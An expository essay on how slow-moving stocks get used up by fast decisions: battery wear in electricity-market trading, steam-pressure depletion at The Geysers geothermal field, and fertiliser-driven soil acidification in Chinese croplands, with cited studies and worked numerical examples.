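A grid battery loses capacity with use, much as a catalyst loses activity, but its owner, usually through software, decides many times a day whether to use some of that capacity up. The software buys electricity when the price is low, stores it, and sells it when the price is high, a trade called arbitrage. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) explain in *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* that the profit depends on how much the price moves, not on how high it is. A day of high but steady prices may not justify even one cycle of charging and discharging, while a day of lower prices with three sharp peaks may justify three. Owners can also earn money by holding power in reserve for the grid operator, which causes little wear because the battery mostly sits idle.

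Holtorf and Shin (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, note that a battery earns trading income within minutes to hours, while the cost of the wear appears over years. Owners usually retire a grid battery when its capacity falls to 80 per cent of its original level. Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, link this limit to manufacturers' warranties and to the risk that capacity will fall faster below it.

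### Wear from cycling and wear from age

Repeated charging and discharging makes cracks grow in the battery's active materials, like fatigue in a part under repeated load. Capacity also falls while the battery is idle. In Holtorf and Shin's model, a side reaction at the negative electrode consumes lithium and leaves a film that keeps thickening whether or not the battery is in use. This *calendar ageing* depends on temperature and on how fully charged the battery is.

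Deep cycles do far more damage than shallow ones. Xu and colleagues cite a small lithium-ion cell that can perform more than 50,000 cycles if each uses 10 per cent of its capacity, but only 500 if each uses all of it. Shallow cycling therefore lets ten times as much energy pass through the cell. For the battery in their own simulations, the share of life that one cycle uses up is

Φ(δ) = 0.000524 × δ^2.03,

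where δ is the depth of the cycle, from 0 to 1. Two half-depth cycles move as much energy as one full cycle but cause about half the wear.

A trading battery rarely charges and discharges in regular cycles, so engineers identify its cycles by *rainflow counting*, a method from the study of stress in materials. They list the charge levels at which the battery switched between charging and discharging, take four in a row, and compare the three swings between them. If the middle swing is no larger than either neighbour, they count it as a full cycle, delete its two end points, and start again. Otherwise they move along by one point. They count the swings left at the end as half cycles.

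For example, a battery might go from 90 per cent full to 60, up to 70, down to 30 and back to 90. Counting each discharge separately gives one of 30 points and one of 40. Rainflow counting instead gives one cycle of 60 points, between 90 and 30, and a smaller one of 10, between 60 and 70. By the formula above, counting the discharges separately would underestimate the wear by a third.

The cost of selling one more megawatt-hour therefore depends on the charge levels at which the battery switched between charging and discharging earlier in the day. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, Kwon and Zhu (2021) gave a learning controller extra variables that record these levels. In tests with real market data, it performed better than a controller that used a simpler, linear estimate of wear.

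### A 30-dollar trade that costs 50 dollars

Suppose a 1 MWh battery costs $200,000 to replace and lasts 4,000 full cycles, so each full cycle costs $50 in wear. Suppose also that the spread, the difference between the day's low and high prices, is always $30 per MWh. For simplicity, this example ignores calendar ageing and the energy lost in charging.

An algorithm that counts only trading income will accept a trade that earns $30 every day. After 4,000 days, or about eleven years, these trades will have earned $120,000 and used up a $200,000 battery, even though every monthly report showed a profit.

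Subtracting $50 from the score for each cycle would stop these trades. That is right for someone deciding whether to buy or replace a battery. But an owner who already has the battery and can't sell it should accept the $30, because leaving it idle would earn nothing. The replacement cost is only sometimes the right *wear price*, the amount a trader charges itself for using up the battery's life.

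### The same prices with and without a wear charge

Xu and colleagues simulated a 20 MW battery with 12.5 MWh of storage, using 2015 prices from south-east Massachusetts, part of the ISO New England market. They compared three traders. One ignored wear, another assigned a constant wear cost to each megawatt-hour discharged, and the third assigned a higher cost as a discharge went deeper. The net figures below are the year's revenue minus the cost of cycling wear, valued at replacement cost.

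| Market | Wear charge | Revenue a year | Expected life | Net a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead | None | $138,800 | 2.9 years | −$775,000 |
| Day-ahead | Constant | $0 | 10.0 years | $0 |
| Day-ahead | By depth | $21,300 | 9.7 years | $10,000 |
| Real-time, hourly settlement | None | $382,500 | 1.9 years | −$1,243,800 |
| Real-time, hourly settlement | Constant | $197,500 | 9.1 years | $161,300 |
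| Real-time, hourly settlement | By depth | $212,500 | 9.1 years | $173,800 |
| Real-time, five-minute settlement | None | $789,300 | 1.1 years | −$2,101,300 |
| Real-time, five-minute settlement | Constant | $303,800 | 8.2 years | $222,500 |
| Real-time, five-minute settlement | By depth | $372,300 | 8.0 years | $276,300 |

With five-minute settlement, the trader that ignored wear earned more than twice as much in the year as the one that charged for wear according to cycle depth, but the trader that ignored wear also used up 77 per cent of the battery's life through cycling alone. A manager who looked only at annual revenue would have chosen the worst of the three traders.

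The net figures depend on the replacement cost, so lifetime revenue is a useful check. If each year's revenue stayed the same until the battery wore out, the careless trader would earn about $900,000 over the battery's life with five-minute settlement, and the careful one almost $3 million. In the day-ahead market, though, the careless trader would earn about $400,000 and the careful one about $207,000. Prices there moved so little that counting wear at replacement cost left the battery idle too often, at least for an owner who had already bought it.

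None of these batteries would earn back the $3.75 million cost of a new pack. The positive net figures do not include calendar ageing, which uses up a tenth of the battery's life each year, and all the traders had perfect price forecasts.

More recently, Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer-lasting batteries. They simulated a 5 MW, 5 MWh battery in Great Britain for up to 20 years, using 2024 market data. The battery could trade electricity and also sell frequency response, which means charging or discharging within seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. All the strategies below had perfect foresight, and the researchers used a separate, more detailed battery model to calculate the ageing each one caused.

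| Treatment of wear | Lifetime revenue | Time to 80% capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | £4.02 million | 13.8 years |
| Daily limit on cycles | £4.38 million | 15.2 years |
| Linear charge for cycling | £4.92 million | More than 20 years |
| Linear charge for cycling and calendar ageing | £4.60 million | More than 20 years |
| Piecewise charge for cycling | £4.76 million | 16.6 years |
| Piecewise charge for cycling and calendar ageing | £5.32 million | 18.7 years |

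A piecewise charge uses several straight lines to follow the curve of actual wear more closely than one line could. The battery's purchase price is the same in every row, so differences in revenue are also differences in profit before interest and upkeep. The best strategy earned 32 per cent more in total than the one that ignored wear, although their average annual revenues were similar, at about £285,000 and £291,000. Nearly all of the gain came from the extra five years of battery life.

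The strategy that ignored wear was ahead in the early years, as in Massachusetts. The paper's headline gain of up to 16 per cent compares the better ageing model with the linear charge for both kinds of ageing. The gain is only 8 per cent over the linear charge for cycling alone, which did better than the charge for both.

Nnorom, Ogut and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization*, varied the size of the wear charge instead of switching it on and off. They repeated the 2012 day-ahead prices from the Texas market, ERCOT, until a simulated 4.1 MWh battery wore out, which took between 6 and 22 years depending on the wear charge. Longer lives brought lower average revenue per hour but higher total revenue. Their ageing formula makes wear proportional to current, so a resting battery doesn't age at all. A battery that also aged at rest, known as calendar ageing,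 would gain less from waiting for better prices.

### Traders that learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Holtorf and Shin argue that these methods work poorly for batteries because the reward for a trade comes almost at once, but the cost of the wear it causes comes years later. To learn about that cost directly, the software would have to repeatedly simulate years of operation in steps of a few seconds.

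One solution is to charge for the wear immediately. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) describes a controller whose reward is its trading income minus

replacement cost × (health lost) / (1 − health at end of life).

If the $200,000 battery is retired at 80 per cent of its original capacity, each percentage point of lost capacity would cost the controller $10,000. Charging for lost capacity in this way removes the delay, but the controller will still trade badly if the price of wear is wrong.

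A trader that ignores battery wear can also look better in a test than it is. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025), leaving out wear reduced a building system's reported operating costs by 34 per cent in summer and 32 per cent in winter. The paper treats these savings as unrealistic because the batteries would still wear out.

Holtorf and Shin instead calculated the value of the battery's remaining life in advance, working backwards in 100 steps from a nearly worn-out battery to a new one. The trader then weighed each hour's income against the loss of that value. They prepared the method with French market data from 2021 and tested it on prices from 2022 onwards. It earned over 10 per cent more than the better of two traders that charged a constant price for lost capacity, even though Holtorf and Shin had tried a wide range of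 prices for both. Part of the advantage may have come from managing the battery's charge better, because the stronger of those two traders had to return its battery to half full after every trading interval.

### When age would end the battery's life anyway

One objection to charging for every cycle is that the battery may reach the end of its life through age first. Suppose the $200,000 battery must be retired after ten years, however little it is used. One full cycle a day would use only about 3,650 of its 4,000 cycles, so those cycles would add no cost. A trader that refused a $30 spread to avoid $50 of wear would then forgo the $30 and save nothing.

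The objection holds if the retirement date is fixed, but in most models the two kinds of ageing add up. Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, treat the battery's health as a budget that shrinks by at least a minimum amount every day, even when the battery is idle. Cycling uses up more of the budget and brings retirement closer. But some of the life left unused today would be lost anyway, so each cycle sacrifices less future use.

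The effect on the wear price can be large. Suppose the spread is $40 on half of all days and $90 on the other half. Without calendar ageing or interest, the owner would save all 4,000 cycles for the $90 days and earn $360,000, so each cycle would be worth $90. Now suppose that resting alone would use up the battery in ten years and that each cycle adds further wear.

| Policy | Life | Total income |
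|---|---|---|
| Trade every day | 5.2 years | $124,100 |
| Trade only on $90 days | 6.9 years | $112,800 |

The best policy is now to trade every day. The battery's whole life is worth $124,100 and each cycle uses one four-thousandth of it, so the wear price has fallen from $90 to about $31 per cycle. A trader using the $50 replacement figure would refuse the $40 trades and lose 9 per cent of the income.

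Whether calendar ageing or cycling does more damage depends partly on the trader. In the five-minute market that Xu and colleagues simulated, calendar ageing caused about four-fifths of the yearly loss of life under the careful trader but about a ninth under the careless one. In *SAGE* (2026), a simulation of batteries trading once a day, cycling caused most of the capacity lost by the end of life. That simulation took its ageing rates as given, so it can't show how much real batteries lose to each.

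### Too low a price, or too high

For a battery that earns a lot, by contrast, replacement cost is too low a price for wear. In *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated trader an exact model of how its battery aged, so that only the wear price could be wrong, and tried many prices. With no interest, the battery earned most over its life when the trader priced each unit of lost capacity at about six times its replacement cost. At 5 per cent interest, the best price was about three times the replacement cost. A badly chosen price could reduce lifetime profit by 30 to 50 per cent.

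The best multiple was roughly the battery's lifetime revenue, discounted for interest, divided by its purchase price. This means the trader should charge what the remaining capacity could earn (its shadow price). For a battery that will never repay its purchase price, such as the one in Massachusetts, this charge is below replacement cost.

Replacement cost was the right price for wear in the earlier case of the machine run too fast because the owner planned to buy another. It can be too low for a battery owner who does not. Suppose the spreads in the last example were $60 and $300. An owner with one battery and no plan to replace it would earn about $344,000 by trading every day and $376,000 by skipping the $60 days, so a wear price of $50 is too low. An owner who replaces each worn-out battery for $200,000 would net about $75 a day by trading every day and $70 by skipping the $60 days,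 so $50 is right.

Kumtepeli and colleagues suggest estimating the wear price by averaging recent ratios of revenue to capacity lost. In their simulation, this came within 0.03 per cent of the best constant price. They warn that it works only if recent revenue is a good guide to future revenue and the battery ages slowly and smoothly. Umenberger and Rasmussen found another weakness, which is that an average of daily ratios gives a day with hardly any trading as much weight as a busy one. In a simple example where the best price was about 0.87, the average settled near 0.41, so the trader used up its battery too early and collected 140 units of reward out of a possible 174. Dividing total revenue by total wear, with a correction for how fast the battery was ageing, raised the reward to 171.

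Interest and finance also lower the price put on battery wear. Umenberger and Rasmussen point out that a developer may have finance for only five years, even if gentle use would make the battery last for fifteen. Capacity left after that is worth little to the developer unless a buyer will pay for it. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, the strategy that ignored wear became the best of the six once the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future income loses value, reached 19.9 per cent. The best strategy can therefore differ between owners of the same battery.

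Setting the price of wear too high also costs money, though the loss is harder to see because nothing wears out. In the Massachusetts simulation, the constant charge left the battery idle in the day-ahead market for a year. Under the wear formula, at a replacement cost of $300,000 per MWh, the constant charge comes to about $165 for each MWh discharged. The charge by depth starts at about $10 for the first sixteenth of the battery's capacity and reaches about $260 near the deepest discharge allowed. The constant charge therefore ruled out trades on which the trader charging by depth earned almost twice the cost of wear.

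The British results include a similar mistake, in which linear charges for wear kept the battery above 80 per cent capacity for all 20 years but earned less than the best strategy. Adding calendar ageing to the linear charge reduced revenue by 6.5 per cent because the charge was already too high. Adding it to the piecewise charge raised revenue by 11.8 per cent. A more complete account of wear can therefore reduce a trader's revenue if another part of the calculation is wrong.

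### Measuring a battery while it works

All these methods require a figure for remaining capacity, which can't be read directly from a working battery. *Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (2026) estimates capacity by dividing the charge that a group of cells delivers by the fall in its state of charge (how full it is). For example, if the cells deliver 0.2 MWh while falling from 60 to 40 per cent full, their capacity is 1 MWh.

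It is hard to know exactly how full the batteries were. If their charge really fell by 21 percentage points instead of 20, their true capacity is about 0.95 MWh rather than 1 MWh. That 5 per cent error equals more than four years of wear under the best strategy in the British simulation. In a discharge of 80 points, the same one-point error would change the estimate by only a little over 1 per cent. Shallow cycling therefore makes a battery's condition harder to measure, even though it protects the battery.

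Operators can estimate how full a cell is from its resting voltage, but in some ranges the voltage hardly changes as the cell empties. *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell* (2026), which uses field data from a second-life battery system, reports wider uncertainty for cells whose data lie in these flat ranges or cover little of the charge range. The relation between voltage and charge also shifts as cells age. For this reason, the study of field faults relies more on comparing groups of cells in the same module than on the exact capacity of any one group. These comparisons can reveal a weak group but can miss a decline that affects all groups equally.

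The cycle count changes first, because every trade adds to it. Combined with a wear formula, it can show within days that a trader is too aggressive, long before any loss of capacity would exceed the measurement error. But it measures use rather than condition, so it doesn't detect calendar ageing or cell faults.

Internal resistance indicates a battery's condition because it rises as the film on the electrode thickens. Engineers can estimate it without a deep discharge, from the change in voltage when the current changes, although temperature and charge level affect the reading. Xia and colleagues note that power loss from ageing rarely limits a grid battery, since most charge and discharge at moderate rates. Resistance can therefore rise for some time without reducing revenue. In Holtorf and Shin's model, the film thickens in step with the loss of capacity, so resistance does not start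 rising before capacity falls. Its advantage is that operators can check it more often.

In a capacity test, the operator fully charges and then fully discharges the battery under controlled conditions. This measures lost capacity most directly but takes the longest to reveal a problem. For the $200,000 battery, a test costs $50 in wear from the deep cycle plus a day's lost trading. That is a small cost if the result corrects a wear charge that the software will apply to thousands of later trades.

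## Reservoir pressure at The Geysers geothermal field

At The Geysers, a geothermal field about 75 miles north of San Francisco, several companies took steam from the same underground reservoir, and each could leave part of the cost of depleting it to its neighbours. A catalyst bed or a grid battery, by contrast, usually has one owner, who eventually pays for using it up. Steam output was the fast variable, and the slow variable was the reservoir pressure that drives steam up the wells. For years, the companies made up for falling pressure by drilling more wells.

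### Steam out, water in

Scientific American's *California Heats Up over Natural Steam* compares the field to an open-face sandwich, with hot rock at the bottom, a porous layer holding steam in the middle, and a thin caprock on top. The middle layer also holds liquid water. When a well lets steam out, the pressure falls and some of this water boils, replacing part of the steam. At the surface, the steam drives a turbine and condenses, and most of the condensed water evaporates in the plant's cooling towers.

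Operators can inject the remaining water back into the reservoir, where the hot rock turns it into steam again. The reservoir therefore has a simple mass balance:

yearly change in stock = water injected + natural inflow − steam produced.

Khan and Estabrook (2005), in *New Data Reduction Tools and their Application to The Geysers Geothermal Field*, report that the reservoir has no known significant natural inflow. The amount of fluid in it therefore falls whenever operators inject less than they extract. From 1976 to 1980, operators replaced about 24 per cent of the mass they extracted, roughly the amount of water left after evaporation in the cooling towers. They then added water from local streams, which raised the share to about 28 per cent, where it stayed until 1993.

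The field could lose more steam even as it replaced a larger share of what it produced, because production was growing. Replacing 24 per cent of 50 billion kg of steam a year leaves a loss of 38 billion kg. The Geysers produced 112 billion kg in 1987, and replacing 28 per cent of that leaves a loss of 81 billion kg.

The rock was still hot. In *Geysers Loosing Steam*, a trade magazine article from about 1990, Gipe quotes the geologist Carl Austin: "You're just running out of the heat transfer fluid."

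### More plants on falling pressure

The first modern plant opened in 1960 with a capacity of 12 MW. Calpine, which now runs most of the plants, says in its history *The Geysers* that capacity had reached 82 MW by 1968. Khan and Estabrook describe rapid development from 1979 to 1989, even though the pressure of steam flowing from the wells had begun to decline by 1984. Plants with a combined capacity of 403 MW opened in 1985 alone, according to the start-up dates in *The Geysers Geothermal Field Update 1990-2010* (Brophy, Lippmann and colleagues, 2010).

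Steam production peaked at 112 billion kg in 1987, when 21 plants had a total capacity of 2,043 MW. Foulger, Grant and colleagues (1997), in *Industrially induced changes in Earth structure at the geysers geothermal area, California*, put peak generation at about 1,800 MW and the decline that followed at about 10 per cent a year. Gipe reports that by about 1990 the plants were delivering only half their capacity. The Bottle Rock plant, which opened in 1985, closed in 1991.

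Total output is the number of wells multiplied by the output of each, so it can grow while every well produces less. Suppose a field starts with 20 wells and a pressure of 500 psi (pounds per square inch), and gains 20 wells a year until year 10. Each well yields 10 units of steam a year at 500 psi, falling linearly to nothing at 100 psi. After allowing for injection, every 50 units of steam extracted lower the pressure by 1 psi.

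| Year | Wells | Pressure at start of year | Output per well | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 500 psi | 10.0 | 200 |
| 4 | 80 | 476 psi | 9.4 | 753 |
| 7 | 140 | 423 psi | 8.1 | 1,129 |
| 10 | 200 | 351 psi | 6.3 | 1,256 |
| 11 | 200 | 326 psi | 5.7 | 1,131 |
| 15 | 200 | 248 psi | 3.7 | 742 |

The new wells add 198 units in year 2 and only 126 in year 10, while the older wells' losses grow from 2 units to 112. Another 20 wells in year 11 would not have stopped total output from falling.

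Once drilling stops, output drops by 10 per cent a year. This matches the real field because of the numbers chosen, and a real reservoir would decline less smoothly. In the example, drilling more wells postpones the decline in total output but makes it steeper when it comes. With 100 wells instead of 200, output would fall by 5 per cent a year after drilling stopped.

### Several companies, one reservoir

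In this example, the reservoir yields 20,000 units of steam as its pressure falls from 500 to 100 psi, however many wells there are. The 126 units that the new wells produce in year 10 therefore reduce later production from all the wells by the same amount. An operator with a tenth of the wells loses about 13 of those later units and its neighbours lose the other 113, so the operator has reason to act as if the shadow price of pressure were a tenth of its true value. Planning further ahead would not change this, because other companies can take any steam that a patient operator leaves in the ground.

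Brophy and colleagues name seven steam producers at The Geysers in 1990. The largest was Unocal, an oil company. The main buyer of steam was the utility PG&E, which owned most of the power plants. Gipe likens the situation to Garrett Hardin's "Tragedy of the Commons", in which people who share a resource ruin it by each pursuing a private interest. The oil industry's remedy is *unitisation*, in which the owners or a regulator treat the whole oil-bearing formation as one unit and limit how much each owner may take. Gipe says competing interests and a mix of private, state and federal ownership were obstacles to unitisation at The Geysers.

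A single owner might also have drained the field quickly. Gipe reports that most people who testified at state hearings saw the steam as something to mine, repaying the investment as fast as possible while keeping the decline orderly. That can make sense when money now is worth more than money later. But a single owner would have had little reason to pay for so many plants that were then left half idle. Freeport-McMoRan, one of the suppliers, estimated that operators in the southeast of the field should use no more than 70 per cent of their capacity.

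Prices made the cause of the decline harder to see. Gipe describes one supplier, McCullough Oil, which sold steam to a plant owned by the state's Department of Water Resources. The price it received was set by a formula that PG&E had devised. After 1985 that price fell by 60 per cent, and the extra wells McCullough needed would no longer be profitable. PG&E at first blamed the decline on low prices, but later accepted that the reservoir was part of the cause. Both explanations can be right. In the invented field, stopping the drilling in year 10 turns a near-plateau into a steep fall, so a low price that stops drilling can make the decline show earlier even if something else weakened the wells.

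### Warnings before the peak

Companies drilling at The Geysers argued in court that the field's steam would run out, because they wanted a tax deduction for exhaustible deposits. In *Reich v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1972), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding that the steam was finite, lay in a closed reservoir and was already depleting. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Running Out of Steam* (July 1991), published more than twenty years after the companies made their case, said it had seemed safe for PG&E to assume that the steam would last indefinitely.

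The drillers' expert witness was the engineer Henry Ramey. According to *Reich case*, an article on the economics of the ruling, he estimated that the Big Geysers area had 20 to 46 years of productive life left in 1968, or until some time between 1988 and 2014. His estimate covered one part of a field that then had only about 82 MW of generating capacity, and was not a forecast of the 1987 peak. The drillers also stood to gain from showing that the steam would run out.

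Ramey's method needed only pressure and production records. For a gas in a sealed space at constant temperature,

p/z = (p₀/z₀) × (1 − gas produced / gas at the start),

where p is the pressure, z corrects for the difference between a real gas and an ideal one, and p₀ and z₀ are the starting values. If an engineer plots p/z against cumulative production, the points should fall on a straight line. Extending the line to the lowest usable pressure gives the total that the wells can recover. *Production History of the Geysers Steam Field* reports that Ramey applied this to records from 1957 to 1967 and obtained 135 billion lb (61 billion kg) for the shallow zone. Twenty years later the whole field, which also drew on deeper rock, was producing that much in seven months.

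The formula assumes that no water boils to replace the steam. The court accepted that no significant boiling occurred, but this seems to have been wrong. Foulger and colleagues measured the ratio between the speeds of two kinds of seismic wave in the reservoir, which depends on whether the pores hold liquid or steam. The ratio fell further between 1991 and 1994, consistent with lower pressure and with water in the pores turning to steam. The field could therefore supply more steam than a calculation based on steam alone would suggest, but the supply was still finite.

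The companies had good reason to know that the field would decline, but some badly misjudged how fast. Freeport-McMoRan had planned for a gradual loss that would leave time to drill replacement wells, but its wells declined six times faster than expected. PG&E was much more pessimistic. In about 1990, it forecast that generation across the field could fall from 13 billion kWh in 1987 to 6 billion by 2000.

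### Which measurements moved first

Flowing pressure was declining by 1984, which gave about three years' warning before output peaked in 1987. But Khan and Estabrook point out that most of the gauges sat downstream of the valves that control each well's flow. Suppose a well can supply steam at 300 psi and the plant takes it at 100. The operator keeps the valve partly closed, and a gauge on the plant's side reads about 100. If the well weakens to 200 psi, the operator opens the valve further and the gauge still reads about 100, so the pressure record doesn't show the decline.

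Friction in the pipes, the pressure at the plant and steam from other wells on the same line also affected the readings. When operators throttled or closed a well, the reported flowing pressure could rise towards the pressure of a closed well. The average could therefore rise because companies were producing less, even if the pressure underground had not recovered. Khan and Estabrook averaged 137,000 monthly records from about 700 wells, which reduced random errors but not any errors the gauges shared.

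Plotting pressure against cumulative production is more informative than plotting it against time, because it shows how much steam the field yields for each unit of pressure lost. In the southeast of the field, Khan and Estabrook found a nearly straight line from about 1985 to 1997, at roughly 60 billion kg of steam per atmosphere. An engineer could have begun to extend this line about two years before the peak. Ramey's earlier plot shows that the method was available long before then.

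However, a close fit is weak evidence that such a line is meaningful. Khan and Estabrook's line has an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. They drew another line using only the three lowest pressures in every group of 200 readings, a choice they call statistically irrelevant, and its R² was still 0.95. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same years will tend to fall near a straight line when plotted against each other.

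*Decline curve analysis of production data from The Geysers geothermal field* (1987) compiled records for more than 200 wells, grouped them by spacing, and compared them with other researchers' curves from 1972 and 1981. Grouping wells by age and spacing matters because a field-wide average mixes old wells with new ones. Khan and Estabrook found that the averages swung widely during the years of fastest building, as companies drilled wells, kept them closed until a plant was ready, and then opened them. The decline was steadiest only later, when most wells were running with their valves fully open, so the average was hardest to interpret while companies were still deciding whether to build.

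Superheat is how many degrees hotter steam is than the boiling point at its pressure. It rises as the rock dries out, because less water is left to boil and cool the steam. In the southeast, superheat rose in step with production until about 1989, then climbed steeply from 1990 to 1994, so the clear signal came after production had peaked. Horne, Reyes and Li (2003), in *Estimating Water Saturation at the Geysers*, examined records from 503 wells and found that most showed this drying. Superheat was more useful for planning the repair, since very dry rock has spare heat to boil injected water, while rock that is still wet has little.

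Gravity changed earliest of these measurements, and adjusting the valves could not affect it. Removing mass from the ground slightly weakens the pull of gravity above it. *Geodetic analysis of reservoir depletion at the Geyser steam field* found that gravity fell by up to 120 microgals, about one part in eight million, between 1974 and 1977. The ground level changed by up to 6 cm, and the area from which the wells drained steam grew by about 20 per cent. These surveys showed depletion a decade before the peak, but they could not predict when output would fall, because that also depended on how many wells the companies would drill. A mass balance, which needed only the operators' monthly production and injection records, also showed in the 1970s that three-quarters of the extracted mass was not being returned to the ground.

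### Putting the water back

Operators began joint studies of injection in 1989, and a state advisory committee later recommended bringing in water from outside the field. Lake County needed somewhere to send its treated sewage, and in 1997 a 29-mile pipeline began carrying it to the southeastern part of The Geysers. A second pipeline was added in 2003 from Santa Rosa, which was under pressure to discharge less into the Russian River. Calpine says the second pipeline cost $220 million. Together the pipelines deliver up to 20 million gallons a day, or about 28 billion kg a year.

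Replacement across the field rose to about 55 per cent between 1995 and 1997. Some of that increase came from cuts in production, which raise the percentage without adding any water. Khan and Estabrook put replacement at about 80 per cent once the Santa Rosa water arrived. To use that water, Calpine converted 20 wells to high-rate injection. *Performance history of The Geysers steam field, California, USA* (2010) records that ten of them had been producing steam. The company therefore gave up some immediate output to protect later output, the reverse of what the field's operators had done in the 1980s.

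The effect of the water is hard to separate from that of lower production, since wells that produce less steam also decline more slowly. Plotting pressure against the total amount of steam removed helps. In the southeast, the share of produced steam replaced by injected water rose from about 30 to 70 per cent after the Lake County pipeline opened, and from 1998 to 2001 the pressure hardly fell as production continued. This is fairly strong evidence that the injected water slowed the decline. From about 2001, however, the pressure seemed to resume its old rate of decline.

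Calpine estimates that the Lake County water supports about 77 MW of capacity that the field would otherwise lack, and says that its own generation has been stable since 2009. By 2000 Calpine had also bought most of the plants and the steam wells that supplied them, and it built pipes between the plants so that steam could go to another when one shut down. Brophy and colleagues say that this effectively unitised about 80 per cent of the field's production. Because Calpine owned most of the wells, it also bore most of the loss when pressure fell, so it had more reason to inject water.

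Brophy and colleagues link the growth in injection during the 2000s to an increase in small earthquakes in the area, a side effect that measurements of output and pressure do not show.

Calpine's *The Geysers by the Numbers* (2026) gives the company's 13 plants a net capacity of up to 725 MW. Running at that capacity all year, they would generate about 6.4 billion kWh, roughly half the whole field's 1987 total and close to PG&E's pessimistic forecast for 2000. But the outputs that Brophy and colleagues listed for Calpine's plants in 2010, when two more were running, also add up to 725 MW, so the figure may not be a good measure of what the field produced in 2025. The steam figures are more specific. Calpine's 316 active steam wells averaged 36,083 lb an hour each in 2025, which comes to about 45 billion kg over a full year, or 40 per cent of the field's 1987 peak. That total excludes steam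 for the other two plants, which the Northern California Power Agency runs.

If operators still replace 80 per cent of the mass they extract, Calpine's share of the field now loses about 9 billion kg a year, compared with 81 billion for the whole field in 1987. Steam reached the wellhead at an average of 81 psi in 2025. Gipe said every turbine at The Geysers needed 100 psi in about 1990, so the plants must have adapted to lower pressure.

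In June 2026 Constellation's *The Geysers Geothermal Complex Completes 25-Megawatt Expansion Project, Strengthening California Grid Reliability* (2026) announced new capacity at the field, which Constellation now owns through Calpine. The expansion plan included eleven new production wells and two injection wells. As in the 1980s, new wells will raise output at first whether or not reservoir pressure holds, so pressure readings from the older wells nearby will be a better early test of the expansion than its output.

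## Soil acidity in Chinese croplands

Between 1980 and 2010, Chinese farmers tripled their use of nitrogen fertiliser and the country's cereal harvest grew by 70 per cent. The fertiliser also made much of the soil more acidic. The soil's capacity to neutralise acid changed more slowly than the harvest. Farmers, unlike the steam companies at The Geysers, suffer most of the damage themselves, because the acid largely stays in the field where it forms. But soil can neutralise acid for decades with little effect on crops, and the national surveys that could have revealed the change were about twenty years apart.

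### How fertiliser and harvests produce acid

Soil scientists measure acidity as pH. A neutral soil has a pH of 7, and each unit lower means ten times the concentration of hydrogen ions. Most nitrogen fertiliser in China contains either ammonium or urea, which turns into ammonium in the soil. Bacteria then convert the ammonium into nitrate, a process called nitrification:

NH₄⁺ + 2O₂ → NO₃⁻ + H₂O + 2H⁺.

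When a root takes up the nitrate, it releases a hydroxide or bicarbonate ion, which neutralises one of the two hydrogen ions. If rain washes the nitrate below the roots, both hydrogen ions stay behind. Nitrate has a negative charge, so it takes positively charged calcium, magnesium or potassium with it.

Urea produces less acid, because turning it into ammonium uses up one hydrogen ion for each nitrogen atom. Zhu, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced acidification in Chinese croplands as derived from element budgets*, use a formula that gives these net numbers of hydrogen ions per nitrogen atom:

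| Fertiliser | Crop takes up the nitrogen | Nitrogen leaches as nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium | 1 | 2 |
| Urea | 0 | 1 |
| Nitrate | −1 | 0 |

Whatever the fertiliser, the nitrogen that leaches produces more acid than the nitrogen that feeds the crop.

Harvesting also makes the soil more acidic. Apart from nitrogen, crops take up more positively charged nutrients than negatively charged ones, and their roots release hydrogen ions to balance the difference. If the plants rotted where they grew, they would return calcium, magnesium and potassium to the soil and neutralise that acid. Harvesting removes these nutrients, particularly if the farmer takes the straw as well as the grain.

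### How soil neutralises acid

Very little of this acid remains as free hydrogen ions. If water fills 30 per cent of the top 20 cm of a field at pH 5, the water in one hectare contains about 6 moles of hydrogen ions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that nitrogen and harvests together produced almost 11,000 moles per hectare in 2010. The soil neutralises nearly all of this acid, in ways that change as the soil becomes more acidic.

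Where the soil contains calcium carbonate, the acid dissolves it and the pH hardly changes. The top 20 cm of a hectare weighs about 2,400 tonnes, so a soil with 1 per cent carbonate holds 24 tonnes of it, enough to neutralise 480 kmol of hydrogen ions. If 6 kmol were added each year, the carbonate would last 80 years. A farmer who tested only the pH would see little change for most of that time.

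Once the carbonate is gone, hydrogen ions displace the soil's *exchangeable cations*, the calcium, magnesium and potassium held on clay and organic matter. These nutrients leach away with the nitrate, and the pH falls gradually. Crops may still grow well, particularly if the farmer supplies the missing nutrients.

Below a pH of about 5, aluminium minerals begin to neutralise much of the acid:

Al(OH)₃ + 3H⁺ → Al³⁺ + 3H₂O.

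Dissolved aluminium damages roots. The reaction that dissolves it uses three hydrogen ions for each aluminium ion, so its concentration rises with the cube of the hydrogen-ion concentration. A fall from pH 5.5 to 5.0 multiplies the aluminium concentration by about 30, and a further fall to 4.5 does so again. If a crop tolerates up to 500 times the concentration found at pH 5.5, the first fall does no harm but the second stunts its roots. Real soils follow this rule only approximately, partly because organic matter binds some of the aluminium, but the rule helps explain why yields can stay steady for years and then drop quickly.

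### Two surveys, twenty years apart

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Significant acidification in major Chinese croplands*, compared two nationwide surveys and found that soil pH had fallen significantly between the 1980s and the 2000s. They also used paired comparisons at many individual sites and records from long-term plots. According to a Nature news report quoted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2010), there were more than 8,000 samples. Chawla (2010), in *Fertilizers acidify soils*, reported that the average falls in pH ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. A fall of 0.13 means 35 per cent more hydrogen ions, and a fall of 0.80 means six times as many.

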